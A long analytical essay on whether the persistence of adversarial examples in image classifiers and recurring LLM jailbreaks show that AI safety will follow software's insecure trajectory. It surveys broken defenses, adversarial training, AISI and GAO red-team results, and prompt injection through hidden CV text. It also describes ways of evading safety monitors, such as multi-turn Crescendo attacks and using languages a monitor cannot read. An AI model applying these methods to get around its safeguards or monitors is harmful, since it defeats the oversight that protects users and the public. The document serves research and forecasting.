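# Persistent adversarial vulnerability in machine learning as evidence about the future of AI safety

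## What the argument from persistent vulnerability claims

Adversarial vulnerability is the tendency of a machine-learning system to fail on inputs that someone has designed to make it fail. Machine learning produces software by fitting numbers to examples, rather than by having a programmer write the rules. Its most common form today is the neural network. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind a chatbot, is a neural network fitted to a very large body of text. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misread it. They later found similar weaknesses in language models, and nobody has found a general fix for either problem.

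The argument from persistent vulnerability is that ordinary software has stayed insecure despite decades of repair, and machine learning has so far looked much the same, so safety problems in AI systems will probably persist too. The argument combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

### The vocabulary

An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to researchers in AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), Nicholas Carlini showed a photograph of a tabby cat that an image classifier labeled correctly with 88% confidence. After a change to the pixels that hardly any viewer would notice, the same classifier labeled it guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini said that this mistake harms nobody, but it bothered him because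 any five-year-old can do the task.

Researchers like this problem because they can define it exactly. Given an image *x* with the correct label *y* and a classifier *f*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give an example limit of 8/255, or about 3% of the range from black to full brightness. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under the strongest allowed attack. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because changing nothing is an allowed attack.

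A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. For example, a pupil might find a way of asking that gets an answer from a homework tutor that must never give answers away. A *universal jailbreak* is one reusable technique that works on a whole category of forbidden requests, such as every question in the pupil's subject. Testers set different thresholds for how much of the category it has to work on.

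*Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user's intent. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses an LLM to score job applications. One candidate has put invisible text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The user is the victim here, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an article on security technologist Bruce Schneier's site, uses "prompt injection" for both.

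No claim that a system is secure means much without a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. The candidate with the doctored CV wants an interview, knows that some LLM will read the application, and may change nothing except the CV. Biggio and Roli, in *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 history of the field, sort attackers by how much they know, and a spam filter serves to illustrate the levels:

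- *White-box*: the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the fitted numbers (the parameters). An engineer testing her own company's filter is in this position.
- *Grey-box*: the attacker knows the kind of system but not its data or parameters. A marketer who knows that the filter weighs individual words can build a rough copy at home and practice on that.
- *Black-box*: the attacker can only send inputs and watch what comes back. The marketer mails himself newsletters and checks which ones reach the inbox.

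Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker knows what the system is for. Work on language models has broadened the old categories. A white-box attacker on an image classifier could read the parameters but not change them. Rando and colleagues point out that researchers now often let the attacker retrain the language model, and rarely limit what the attacker may type.

*Robustness* is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone is trying to make it fail. *Adversarial training* means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to withstand them. A *safety classifier* is a separate, usually smaller model that flags or blocks harmful requests and outputs. *Safeguards* are everything that stands between a user and harmful output, including safety classifiers, the model's own trained refusals, monitoring and account bans. *Red-teaming* is an authorized attempt to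 break a system in order to measure and improve it. An *adaptive attack* is designed around a particular defense by someone who knows that defense. Older attacks that were not designed this way are a weak test of a defense.

### Attacks are not accidents

Machine-learning systems also fail when nobody is trying to make them fail. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) treats such failures as a separate problem, using examples of stop signs that are tilted, half hidden, or held upside down by a traffic officer who wants cars to disregard them. Unlike a branch that happens to cover a sign, an attacker will try something else once the car's software learns to see past the obstruction. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's AI red team, likewise distinguishes adversarial users from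 benign ones who run into a failure by chance.

Carlini argues that if a determined adversary cannot make a system fail in some way, chance will not do so either, because an adversary could always have copied whatever chance did. But a system that fails only once in a million ordinary uses might still fail every time for someone who has found the right input. An impressive record in everyday use therefore gives a forecaster little evidence about robustness to attack, which is what the argument from persistent vulnerability concerns.

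### Two candidate trajectories

A *reference class* is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. To predict whether a kitchen renovation will finish late, a forecaster can study the builder's plan or count how many of the last twenty renovations on the street finished late. If fifteen did, the base rate is 75%, and the forecaster starts there and adjusts for whatever is special about this kitchen. Choosing the class is difficult because the same renovation also belongs to other classes, such as jobs by this builder or jobs without plumbing, which may have quite different rates.

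AI robustness has two obvious candidate trajectories. One is the *software trajectory*, in which people keep finding and exploiting flaws despite decades of repair. Biggio and Roli's history of spam is an example. Filters learned to read the text of messages, so spammers misspelled the telltale words and added innocent ones. In 2005 spammers began putting the text inside pictures. Defenders responded with fingerprints of known pictures and software that reads text from images, and spammers then obscured the pictures with random noise. Defenders trained classifiers on the pictures' visual features, and the volume of image spam fell, but spam continued. Whether this counts as failure depends on whether one looks at image spam or at spam as a whole, and much of the disagreement about AI depends on a similar choice.

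On the *engineered-systems trajectory*, the rate of harm falls steeply as experience accumulates. Commercial aviation is the usual model. Investigators work out why an aircraft crashed, regulators change the rules, and the fix reaches every aircraft of the type. These lessons come from fatal accidents, and Hendrycks and colleagues quote the industry's saying that its regulations "are written in blood". They also describe a lapse in which Boeing, hurrying to keep pace with competitors, built the 737 MAX with unsafe design choices, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. The main reason to doubt that aviation is a fair model for a system under attack is that attackers can respond to a fix by looking for another weakness, while metal fatigue does not adapt to repairs.

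### The argument in steps

1. Software has stayed insecure through decades of repair, because attackers adapt to each fix and because new defects are cheap to make.
2. Machine learning has shown the same pattern since 2013: researchers propose defenses, and attackers break them.
3. Whatever kept software insecure is also at work in machine learning, so software is the right reference class.
4. A forecast of AI safety should therefore start from software's base rate, and expect people to go on finding and exploiting flaws.

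This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Writers on the subject tend to state one or two steps and leave the rest implicit, most often step 3.

The most vivid evidence for step 1 comes from a practitioner who writes as elspood and had worked in offensive and defensive security for over twenty years. Elspood's *Security Mindset* (2022) describes a client whose website had a flaw that let outsiders run their own code in a visitor's browser. Elspood reported the same flaw in the same form every year, because the client's developers kept writing more elaborate filters against the previous year's attack without fixing the cause. Shipping a defect can also be cheap for a company, and therefore rational, because customers bear much of the cost of a breach. The retailer TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price soon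 recovered. Anecdotes from one career cannot establish a base rate, but they do provide a mechanism that is not specific to websites.

Step 2 may understate how persistent the vulnerability has been. Biggio and Roli object to histories that begin with deep networks, because researchers had shown by 2004 that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool a spam filter. Of the later period, Carlini says that the field wrote over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on the cat-and-guacamole problem. Carlini also co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* and *Position*, so the three works are not independent sources, and their agreement is partly due to his involvement in all of them.

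Critics dispute Step 3 from both sides, and several of the security specialists who doubt it think the comparison to software is too optimistic. Carlini observes that no simple procedure finds all the bugs in a compiled program, so people must hunt for them one at a time. Such a procedure does exist for image classifiers, because the mathematics used to train a classifier can also be used to find inputs that break it. Defenders therefore had a far better testing tool than software engineers ever had, and they still could not build defenses that held. He thinks language models lack even that tool. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that safety practices for electromechanical hardware did not carry over to software. They expect software's practices not to carry over to machine learning, where nobody can localize an error and correct it with a short patch.

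David C makes the most specific objection, which is that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was. SQL injection is an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the site's database. Developers can stop it completely by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database never treats the typed text as a command. An LLM has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's hidden line in one stream of text and predicts what comes next.

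The objection from the other side is mostly to step 4. Quintin Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, denies that intuitions from computer security predict how hard AI alignment will be, arguing that most human endeavors are unlike computer security. A training process is not an opponent looking for holes in its designers' work. This seems right, but it doesn't apply to jailbreaks and prompt injection, which do involve human attackers. Elspood, who expects alignment to be far harder than securing software, partly concedes the point in the comments under the post, calling alignment "an oblique or orthogonal problem in many ways" and saying that people could conceivably solve it first. Step 4 follows from the earlier steps only if "AI safety" means something narrower than alignment, namely how well AI systems resist people who are trying to make them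 do harm.

### Three replies

Rando and colleagues come closest to replying that the history already settles the matter. They hold that the field never solved the well-defined problem with images and has since moved to a worse one, in which nobody has a formal definition of a "harmful" answer and people find better attacks than any automatic search does. They warn that another decade of such work may produce no meaningful progress. An article on Schneier on Security says that general safeguards are impossible with today's LLMs, but admits that nobody knows whether an immune one could be built. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR.AI, argues that progress on robustness has been modest despite much attention, so researchers should look for alignment methods that still work when the systems involved are vulnerable.

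Another reply is that models are still becoming more robust, and that a forecast based on past results misses this. Rando and colleagues report that this view is prevalent in their field and that its supporters point to newer models, which are demonstrably harder to attack than their predecessors. They accept that the average attack may well fail more often now, but say that the worst case has barely improved and that most models still produce harmful output under attack. A defender of the gains can answer that it matters a good deal whether a successful attack takes a minute or a month.

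The remaining reply accepts software as the reference class but disputes what its record shows. David C says SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. Bullwinkel and colleagues agree that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete, but they see raising the cost of an attack as a realistic goal. They suggest that engineers could largely control prompt injection without eliminating it, as they have with buffer overflows, an old class of memory error. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as only the first step in a longer attack, which gives defenders later steps to block. However, Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) notes that a model runs on a computer attached to the internet, and predicts that attackers will get in through the conventional software around it. Even a perfectly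 robust model would therefore be exposed to software's security problems, however well or badly those are controlled.

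## Image classifiers since 2013 as evidence for the software trajectory

Image classifiers have the longest and most precise record in this debate. Researchers have broken nearly every proposed defense, and in that respect the record is much like software's. But one method has survived, and its results have improved slowly for years.

### Two groups find the problem in 2013

Spammers had long been fooling learned filters, but research on such attacks had mostly covered *linear* classifiers, which multiply each input feature by a fixed weight and add up the results, and a few others that are similarly easy to analyze. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) extended this research to any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input, which includes neural networks. Such a classifier has a *gradient*, a list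 of how much a small change to each feature would raise or lower the score. An attacker who can compute the gradient can tell which features matter. The group used gradients to attack systems that detect malicious PDF files and found them easy to evade.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) came to the problem while studying how networks represent images, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. For every network and picture they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labeled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich".

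Random noise was much less effective. When the group added so much of it to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. Digits altered to fool one model also fooled between 2% and 87% of the time when shown to another, depending on the pair. Some fooled both networks even when the two had learned from entirely different images, so an attacker might not need access to the target.

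### Why many tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. An early guess had been nearly the opposite, that the networks draw very irregular boundaries between categories.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a classifier that really is linear. A color picture 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs (*n*), one for the red, green and blue of each pixel. Suppose the weights have an average size (*m*) of 0.01 and the attacker may change each input by at most 8/255 (*ε*), on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. The attacker raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. All 3,072 changes then push the score the same way, and it rises by

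*ε* × *m* × *n* = 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96

If the classifier turns scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, a shift of that size can raise its confidence in a wrong label from 38% to 62%. Random changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has size 0.01 and a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down, the score typically moves by only about 0.017, because the typical size of a sum of *n* random steps grows with the square root of *n*. This is roughly why Szegedy and colleagues' networks could still classify the noisy digits but not the carefully altered ones.

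The formula also implies that larger pictures should be easier to attack, other things being equal. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reported this pattern across three standard collections. An attacker could change the label of a picture from ImageNet (photographs, typically 224 pixels square) by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel. Pictures from CIFAR-10 (color pictures of ten kinds of object, 32 pixels square) needed changes three times as large, and those from MNIST (gray handwritten digits, 28 pixels square) ten times as large. This evidence is only suggestive, because the collections also differ in other ways.

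Goodfellow and colleagues had more direct evidence. A simple linear model that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of them wrong after their attack, so depth could not be the whole explanation. They also suspected a trade-off, because the nearly linear parts that engineers use to make networks easier to train might also make them vulnerable. The linear account doesn't fully apply to deep networks. A common kind of network consists of many flat pieces joined at their edges, and the account assumes that an altered picture stays on roughly the same piece as the original. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path between the two pictures crossed many pieces, more than a path in a random direction did. The arithmetic is exact for linear classifiers and a useful intuition for other classifiers. Researchers were therefore designing defenses without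 agreeing on what caused the vulnerability.

### Three rounds of broken defenses

By 2017 no defense could get a network to classify altered pictures correctly, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner tested ten of these detectors, from seven papers, and evaded all ten. They counted an attack as successful only if the detector did no better than random guessing.

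The original evaluations had missed this because they relied on weak attacks and often used only MNIST, where defense is easiest. One detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and treated disagreement between the runs as a sign of tampering. Against two weak attacks on MNIST, it caught 96% of altered digits, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. An attack that Carlini and Wagner designed to evade it succeeded 98% of the time. The detector nearly doubled the average size of the changes the attacker had to make, the largest increase that any of the ten detectors achieved. Even so, people often could not tell the altered pictures from the originals, particularly in CIFAR-10.

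The second round concerned defenses that made the gradient, the attackers' main tool, useless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading conference. Seven worked this way, sometimes without their designers having intended it. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly. A classifier with a useless gradient makes as many mistakes as before, but an attacker who relies on the gradient can't find them. The designers had tested mainly with gradient-based attacks and took the attacks' failure as a sign of robustness.

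Thermometer encoding was one of the seven. It replaced the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, like the column in a thermometer, to break the linear behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed. Its designers reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. But pictures altered to fool a different model brought accuracy down to 67%, which was a warning sign because an attacker who knows less about the target should not do better. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training alone scored about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. Another defense resized and padded each picture at random, and its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked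 it over the full range of random choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) listed five warning signs that a model's gradients are useless to an attacker, such as an attack doing worse when it has more information about the model. They cautioned that the list might not catch every case, but other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as sufficient proof that the gradients were usable. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that the list could not serve as a conclusive test.

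Evaluation standards did improve. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defenses that their designers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then broke all thirteen of the recent defenses they selected from three leading conferences.

The designers had usually tested their defenses with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without working out how to adapt it. Others gave the attack a goal that didn't correspond to fooling the classifier, or stopped it too soon. One defense made the network's output change abruptly so that the gradient would be useless to an attacker, and its designers tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps. They claimed 50.0% robust accuracy for a version with adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues reduced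 to 0.16%. A detector with a claimed detection rate of 71.4% caught none of the altered pictures, which was below its false alarm rate on ordinary ones. Another defense was so random that it misclassified unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same picture repeatedly until the defense failed.

Across the three studies, 30 of 32 defenses failed at least partly. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that illustrated different ideas and left out any they expected to fail for the same reason as another, so the 32 are not a random sample. The 2018 study is closer to a full count, since it covered all the papers at one conference that claimed robustness against a fully informed attacker, except two with mathematical guarantees. Carlini co-wrote all three studies, as well as several of the works behind step 2 of the argument, but the results depend little on his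 judgment. In the 2020 study, the creators of twelve of the thirteen defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other group did not reply.

The similarity between the broken defenses and software is less obvious. Spam filters worked for a while before spammers adapted, but most of these defenses never worked. Tramèr and colleagues found that the tools for breaking the thirteen were already well known, and they blamed poor evaluation. Designers have to rule out every attack, while a critic needs to find only one that works, so designers can easily stop testing too early. Forecasters should therefore heavily discount designers' claims that a new defense is robust until skilled outsiders have attacked it. Showing that robustness itself can't improve would take a further argument.

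### Adversarial training

The two defenses that held in the 2018 study were both forms of adversarial training, an idea that goes back to the first papers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on pictures that they kept altering as it learned, and its error rate under their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But their attack took only one step along the gradient, and a network that resists a one-step attack may still fail against an attack that takes many steps.

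Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, in a 2018 paper that Athalye and colleagues examined, used a stronger attack and set the problem out as a contest between two sides:

min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ], with every entry of *δ* between −*ε* and +*ε*

*θ* is the network's parameters, E is the average over training pictures *x* with correct labels *y*, and *L* is the *loss*, a number that is large when the network gives the wrong answer. In the inner part (max), the attacker looks for the change *δ* within the limit that raises the loss the most. In the outer part (min), the defender looks for parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. Ordinary training has only the outer part, with *δ* fixed at zero.

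Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Instead, the trainer takes a batch of pictures, alters each one by following the gradient for several steps, and brings any change that exceeds the limit back within it. The trainer then adjusts the parameters so that the network does better on the altered pictures, and repeats the process with the next batch. If the attack used in training is weak, the resulting defense will be weak too. Thermometer encoding, for example, did worse than plain adversarial training because its designers had trained against an attack that the encoding itself had weakened.

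Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network below the claimed level. They noted, however, that adversarial training was hard to do on a dataset the size of ImageNet, and that a network trained against one kind of change gained only limited protection against others. The second limit is important to the comparison with software because if defenders must choose in advance which attack to train against, attackers can use a different one.

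### The RobustBench record

After so many mistaken claims of robustness, researchers needed a common test. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. It excludes kinds of defense that tend to make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust, such as randomized classifiers. The score is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy because a better attack might find more errors. The leaderboard therefore also records any lower figure that someone obtains with an adaptive attack.

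The figures below are from RobustBench as of April 2026, for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. Each row gives the best model published that year, the lowest robust accuracy anyone has measured for it, and its *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered pictures it labels correctly.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | Mądry and colleagues' network |
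| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% | no new record |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | latest record |

An ordinary undefended network has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The leaderboard has no entries dated after 2024, although researchers may have published better results elsewhere.

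Progress on this toy problem has been slow but real. The share of pictures that the best model gets wrong under attack fell from 56% to 26% in six years, with more than 20 points of the gain in the first two years and fewer than eight in the next four. Defenses also reduce ordinary accuracy less than they used to. The 2018 network was more than seven points less accurate on clean pictures than the undefended one, and the 2024 network is about one point less accurate. Recent records have also needed a great deal of data. The 2023 record-holder trained on 50 million additional synthetic pictures and the 2024 one on 300 million, although the original collection contains only 60,000 real ones. Whether more data and larger networks could close the remaining gap is a question about scaling laws.

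The leaderboard has no human entry for comparison. But Croce and colleagues took their limits on the attacker's changes from earlier work, which had chosen them so that the correct label should stay the same. Someone who can name the object in the original picture should therefore lose little or no accuracy when an attacker alters it. The best network loses 20 points, even though the pictures are only 32 pixels square and show one of only ten kinds of object, and the attacker must keep every change almost invisible.

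Adaptive attacks still lower some of the claimed accuracies. One 2024 entry adds an extra component to the record-holding network and scores 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would put it first. A tailored attack lowered that to 73.10%, slightly below the same network without the addition. A tailored attack also lowered a 2021 entry from 71.28% to 64.20%. These drops are far smaller than the collapses of 2018 and 2020, and no later attack has reduced the accuracy of the leading adversarially trained models to near zero. For example, Athalye and colleagues measured Mądry and colleagues' network at 47% in 2018, and the leaderboard now lists it at 44%, after years in which researchers routinely tested new attacks on it.

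Claims that new defenses protect image classifiers have been about as unreliable as software companies' claims that their latest releases are secure. Adversarial training has progressed more like ordinary engineering, with gains that mostly last, but progress has been slow and the problem remains unsolved after more than a decade. Neither pattern matches the steep fall in harm that defines the engineered-systems trajectory.

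### The dispute over realistic attackers

Some researchers doubt that either record is very relevant to security. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that most research on defenses concerned an artificial contest with no clear link to a real security problem. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down, and doesn't need to make the change invisible.

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers give attackers too much access, letting them know everything about a model and query it without limit, while expecting a defense to be nearly perfect and to sit inside the model. All 31 defenses against such attacks in a widely used open-source toolbox from IBM either filter the inputs or change the model itself. A company that deploys a model can also restrict access to it, watch for strange query patterns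 and block the accounts responsible.

Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper about software that looks for improper access to hospital records. The attacker in that paper is a nurse or doctor who has full access to the detection model and knows at least part of the hospital's access log, which has about 82,000 entries a week. They ask how a nurse would obtain the model, and how the queries needed to study it would escape notice. Even the version of the attack that uses partial knowledge requires knowing about 30% of the log, or nearly 25,000 entries. A physician who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140 entries. Anyone with enough access to carry out the attack could probably bypass the detector altogether.

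This stems from a disagreement about what robustness means. Athalye and colleagues hold that if finding an adversarial example takes one second against one defense and ten against another, the second defense is no more robust, all else being equal. That makes sense if the question is whether a safe classifier exists. But a company whose staff watch for attacks can benefit from delay, and Eykholt and colleagues count giving defenders time to react among the purposes of security.

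The usual reply is that robustness to small changes is necessary even if it isn't sufficient, as Croce and colleagues describe it. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a classifier that fails at 8/255 also fails under any looser limit. But real attackers can't always make the small changes that would fool a classifier. Biggio and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that someone disguising a malicious PDF file can't simply remove content from it, and that adding content may alter several features at once. A model could therefore fail under arbitrary small changes to its inputs and still be hard to fool with a file that has to open and cause harm.

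The evidence on attackers' access to the model favors the pessimists more than Eykholt and colleagues allow. Carlini and Wagner also attacked the ten detectors without knowing their parameters. They trained a substitute on separate data and reused the pictures that fooled it, and all ten detectors failed again. An attacker who practices on a substitute sends the real system very few queries, so monitoring would have little to detect. The attacker would still have to know which defense was in place and how its designers had trained it.

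## Recurring jailbreaks as evidence for the software trajectory

Jailbreaks get past the safeguards of chatbots that people already use, and the developer can respond with a fix. Most of the image defenses that researchers broke never protected a product. The history of jailbreaks is therefore closer to that of software, where flaws and patches also follow one another. It is the second half of the argument that the past already settles the question.

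### The early record, 2022 to 2024

Findings from before 2025 are historical, because they concern models that newer ones have long since replaced. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and users began posting jailbreaks almost at once. One well-known example, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), aimed to make the chatbot drop its safety rules. Kumari writes in *Explained*, an overview for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, that Microsoft researchers described a technique called Crescendo in 2024 and reported that it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

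Developers responded by training models to refuse the attacks they had already seen. They also updated deployed models, often without announcing it, which makes it hard to tell how long any particular jailbreak worked.

### Why safety training fails

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. *Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, gave two explanations of why the refusals fail, and both have become standard.

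One reason jailbreaks work is *competing objectives*. A homework tutor trained never to give answers away has also learned to be helpful and to do what pupils ask. Nobody wrote a rule about which aim comes first. Training only adjusted the model until it balanced them correctly on the requests the trainers had thought of. A pupil who finds a request where helpfulness outweighs that restriction will get the answer.

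The other is *mismatched generalization*, in which a model's safety training covers fewer kinds of input than its abilities do. The tutor learned algebra from text in dozens of languages, but its developer may have trained it to refuse only in English. If a pupil asks in Welsh, the tutor may solve the problem instead of refusing.

Neither explanation suggests that making a model larger will fix the problem by itself. A larger model's training objectives still conflict, and it can respond to more kinds of request, perhaps more than its safety training covers. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

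This supplies part of what step 3 of the argument from persistent vulnerability needs, a cause that machine learning shares with software. Programs also have to be both useful and secure, and each new feature can behave in ways that nobody has tested. But Wei and colleagues were explaining why refusals trained into the model fail. A separate safety classifier does not have to be helpful, so competing objectives affect it much less. Only tests of whole systems, with the classifiers running, can show whether the added layers resist jailbreaks.

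### A universal jailbreak in every system tested

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) red-teams whole systems in partnership with leading developers. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

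Several companies had added defenses by that time. OpenAI was training models to reason about its safety rules before answering, Anthropic was running classifiers on conversations in real time, and developers were putting more effort into finding universal jailbreaks and patching them quickly. AISI reported significant progress on requests about biological weapons, where the expert time needed for a jailbreak rose about 40-fold between two systems released six months apart. Progress in other areas was much more limited. A monitor built to catch questions about biology may do nothing about other requests. Mismatched generalization can also defeat a classifier. If the monitor is weaker than the model it monitors, an attacker may be able to converse with the model in a language that the monitor doesn't understand.

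Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have fewer options. Users can cheaply remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitors, and developers can't patch copies they don't host.

AISI's unbroken run of successes is strong evidence that flaws persist, but weak evidence about whether safeguards are improving. A system fails if experts find one universal jailbreak, however long the search takes. AISI would have got the same results if safeguards had not improved at all, or if they had improved every year and were still imperfect. People have so far kept finding flaws, which is all the software trajectory requires.

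### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol

In spring 2026 AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration issue prevented AISI from verifying that the final version worked. GPT-5.5 was already available to the public when the results came out.

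GPT-5.6 followed that summer in three versions, of which Sol is the most capable. OpenAI describes AISI's tests in the model's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's capabilities and risks. They worked in rounds, with AISI reporting jailbreaks and OpenAI improving the system in response. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing software to exploit them, and they appeared to leave its abilities intact.

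AISI had far more access than an ordinary attacker would. Its testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and they saw the classifiers' decisions in real time. OpenAI calls this "extensive grey box access". An outsider might therefore need much longer than the hours AISI needed.

Even so, the result is bad by OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, and finding a separate jailbreak for each would take a lot of work. AISI repeatedly found universal jailbreaks, which make that work unnecessary. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the ones AISI reported, and it judged the safeguards sufficient for general release. AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. OpenAI didn't claim otherwise,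 and described jailbreaks as "an endemic issue for AI models".

Other models from the first half of 2026 did no better. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, covertly tested the consumer versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini available that spring. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, all four at first refused to help plan an attack, but investigators obtained a plan from each in under 12 hours. Their techniques included Crescendo, which Microsoft had described two years earlier. GAO published the results only in November and did not say which chatbot had produced which plan.

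DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, is the case most like ordinary software. The research organization FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that low-skill attacks succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time in every area it tested. A jailbreak published for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. Elspood's client also had the same flaw in its website every year, but it had tried to block the previous year's attack.

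### Models released since September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and called it much more robust than its predecessors. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company says that it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February. For GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and for Astra it concentrated on the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of adversarial requests that each model refused with the production classifiers switched off:

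| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

The jump is partly a product of the test. OpenAI used attacks that other models had designed to beat earlier GPT models, so the earlier models were bound to score badly. Many designers of image defenses had taken a similar shortcut. The improvement is probably real, because half of the requests came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, and Astra also beat earlier models against attackers that changed their approach over several turns. But the table doesn't show how large the improvement would be against attacks designed for Astra.

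OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four private firms also tested the model and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required the attack to unlock forbidden behavior without making the model much less capable. The firms received feedback on which requests the safeguards had blocked, but OpenAI does not mention giving them the monitor's reasoning. Testers of GPT-5.6 could read that reasoning, so the firms testing Astra may have had a harder task.

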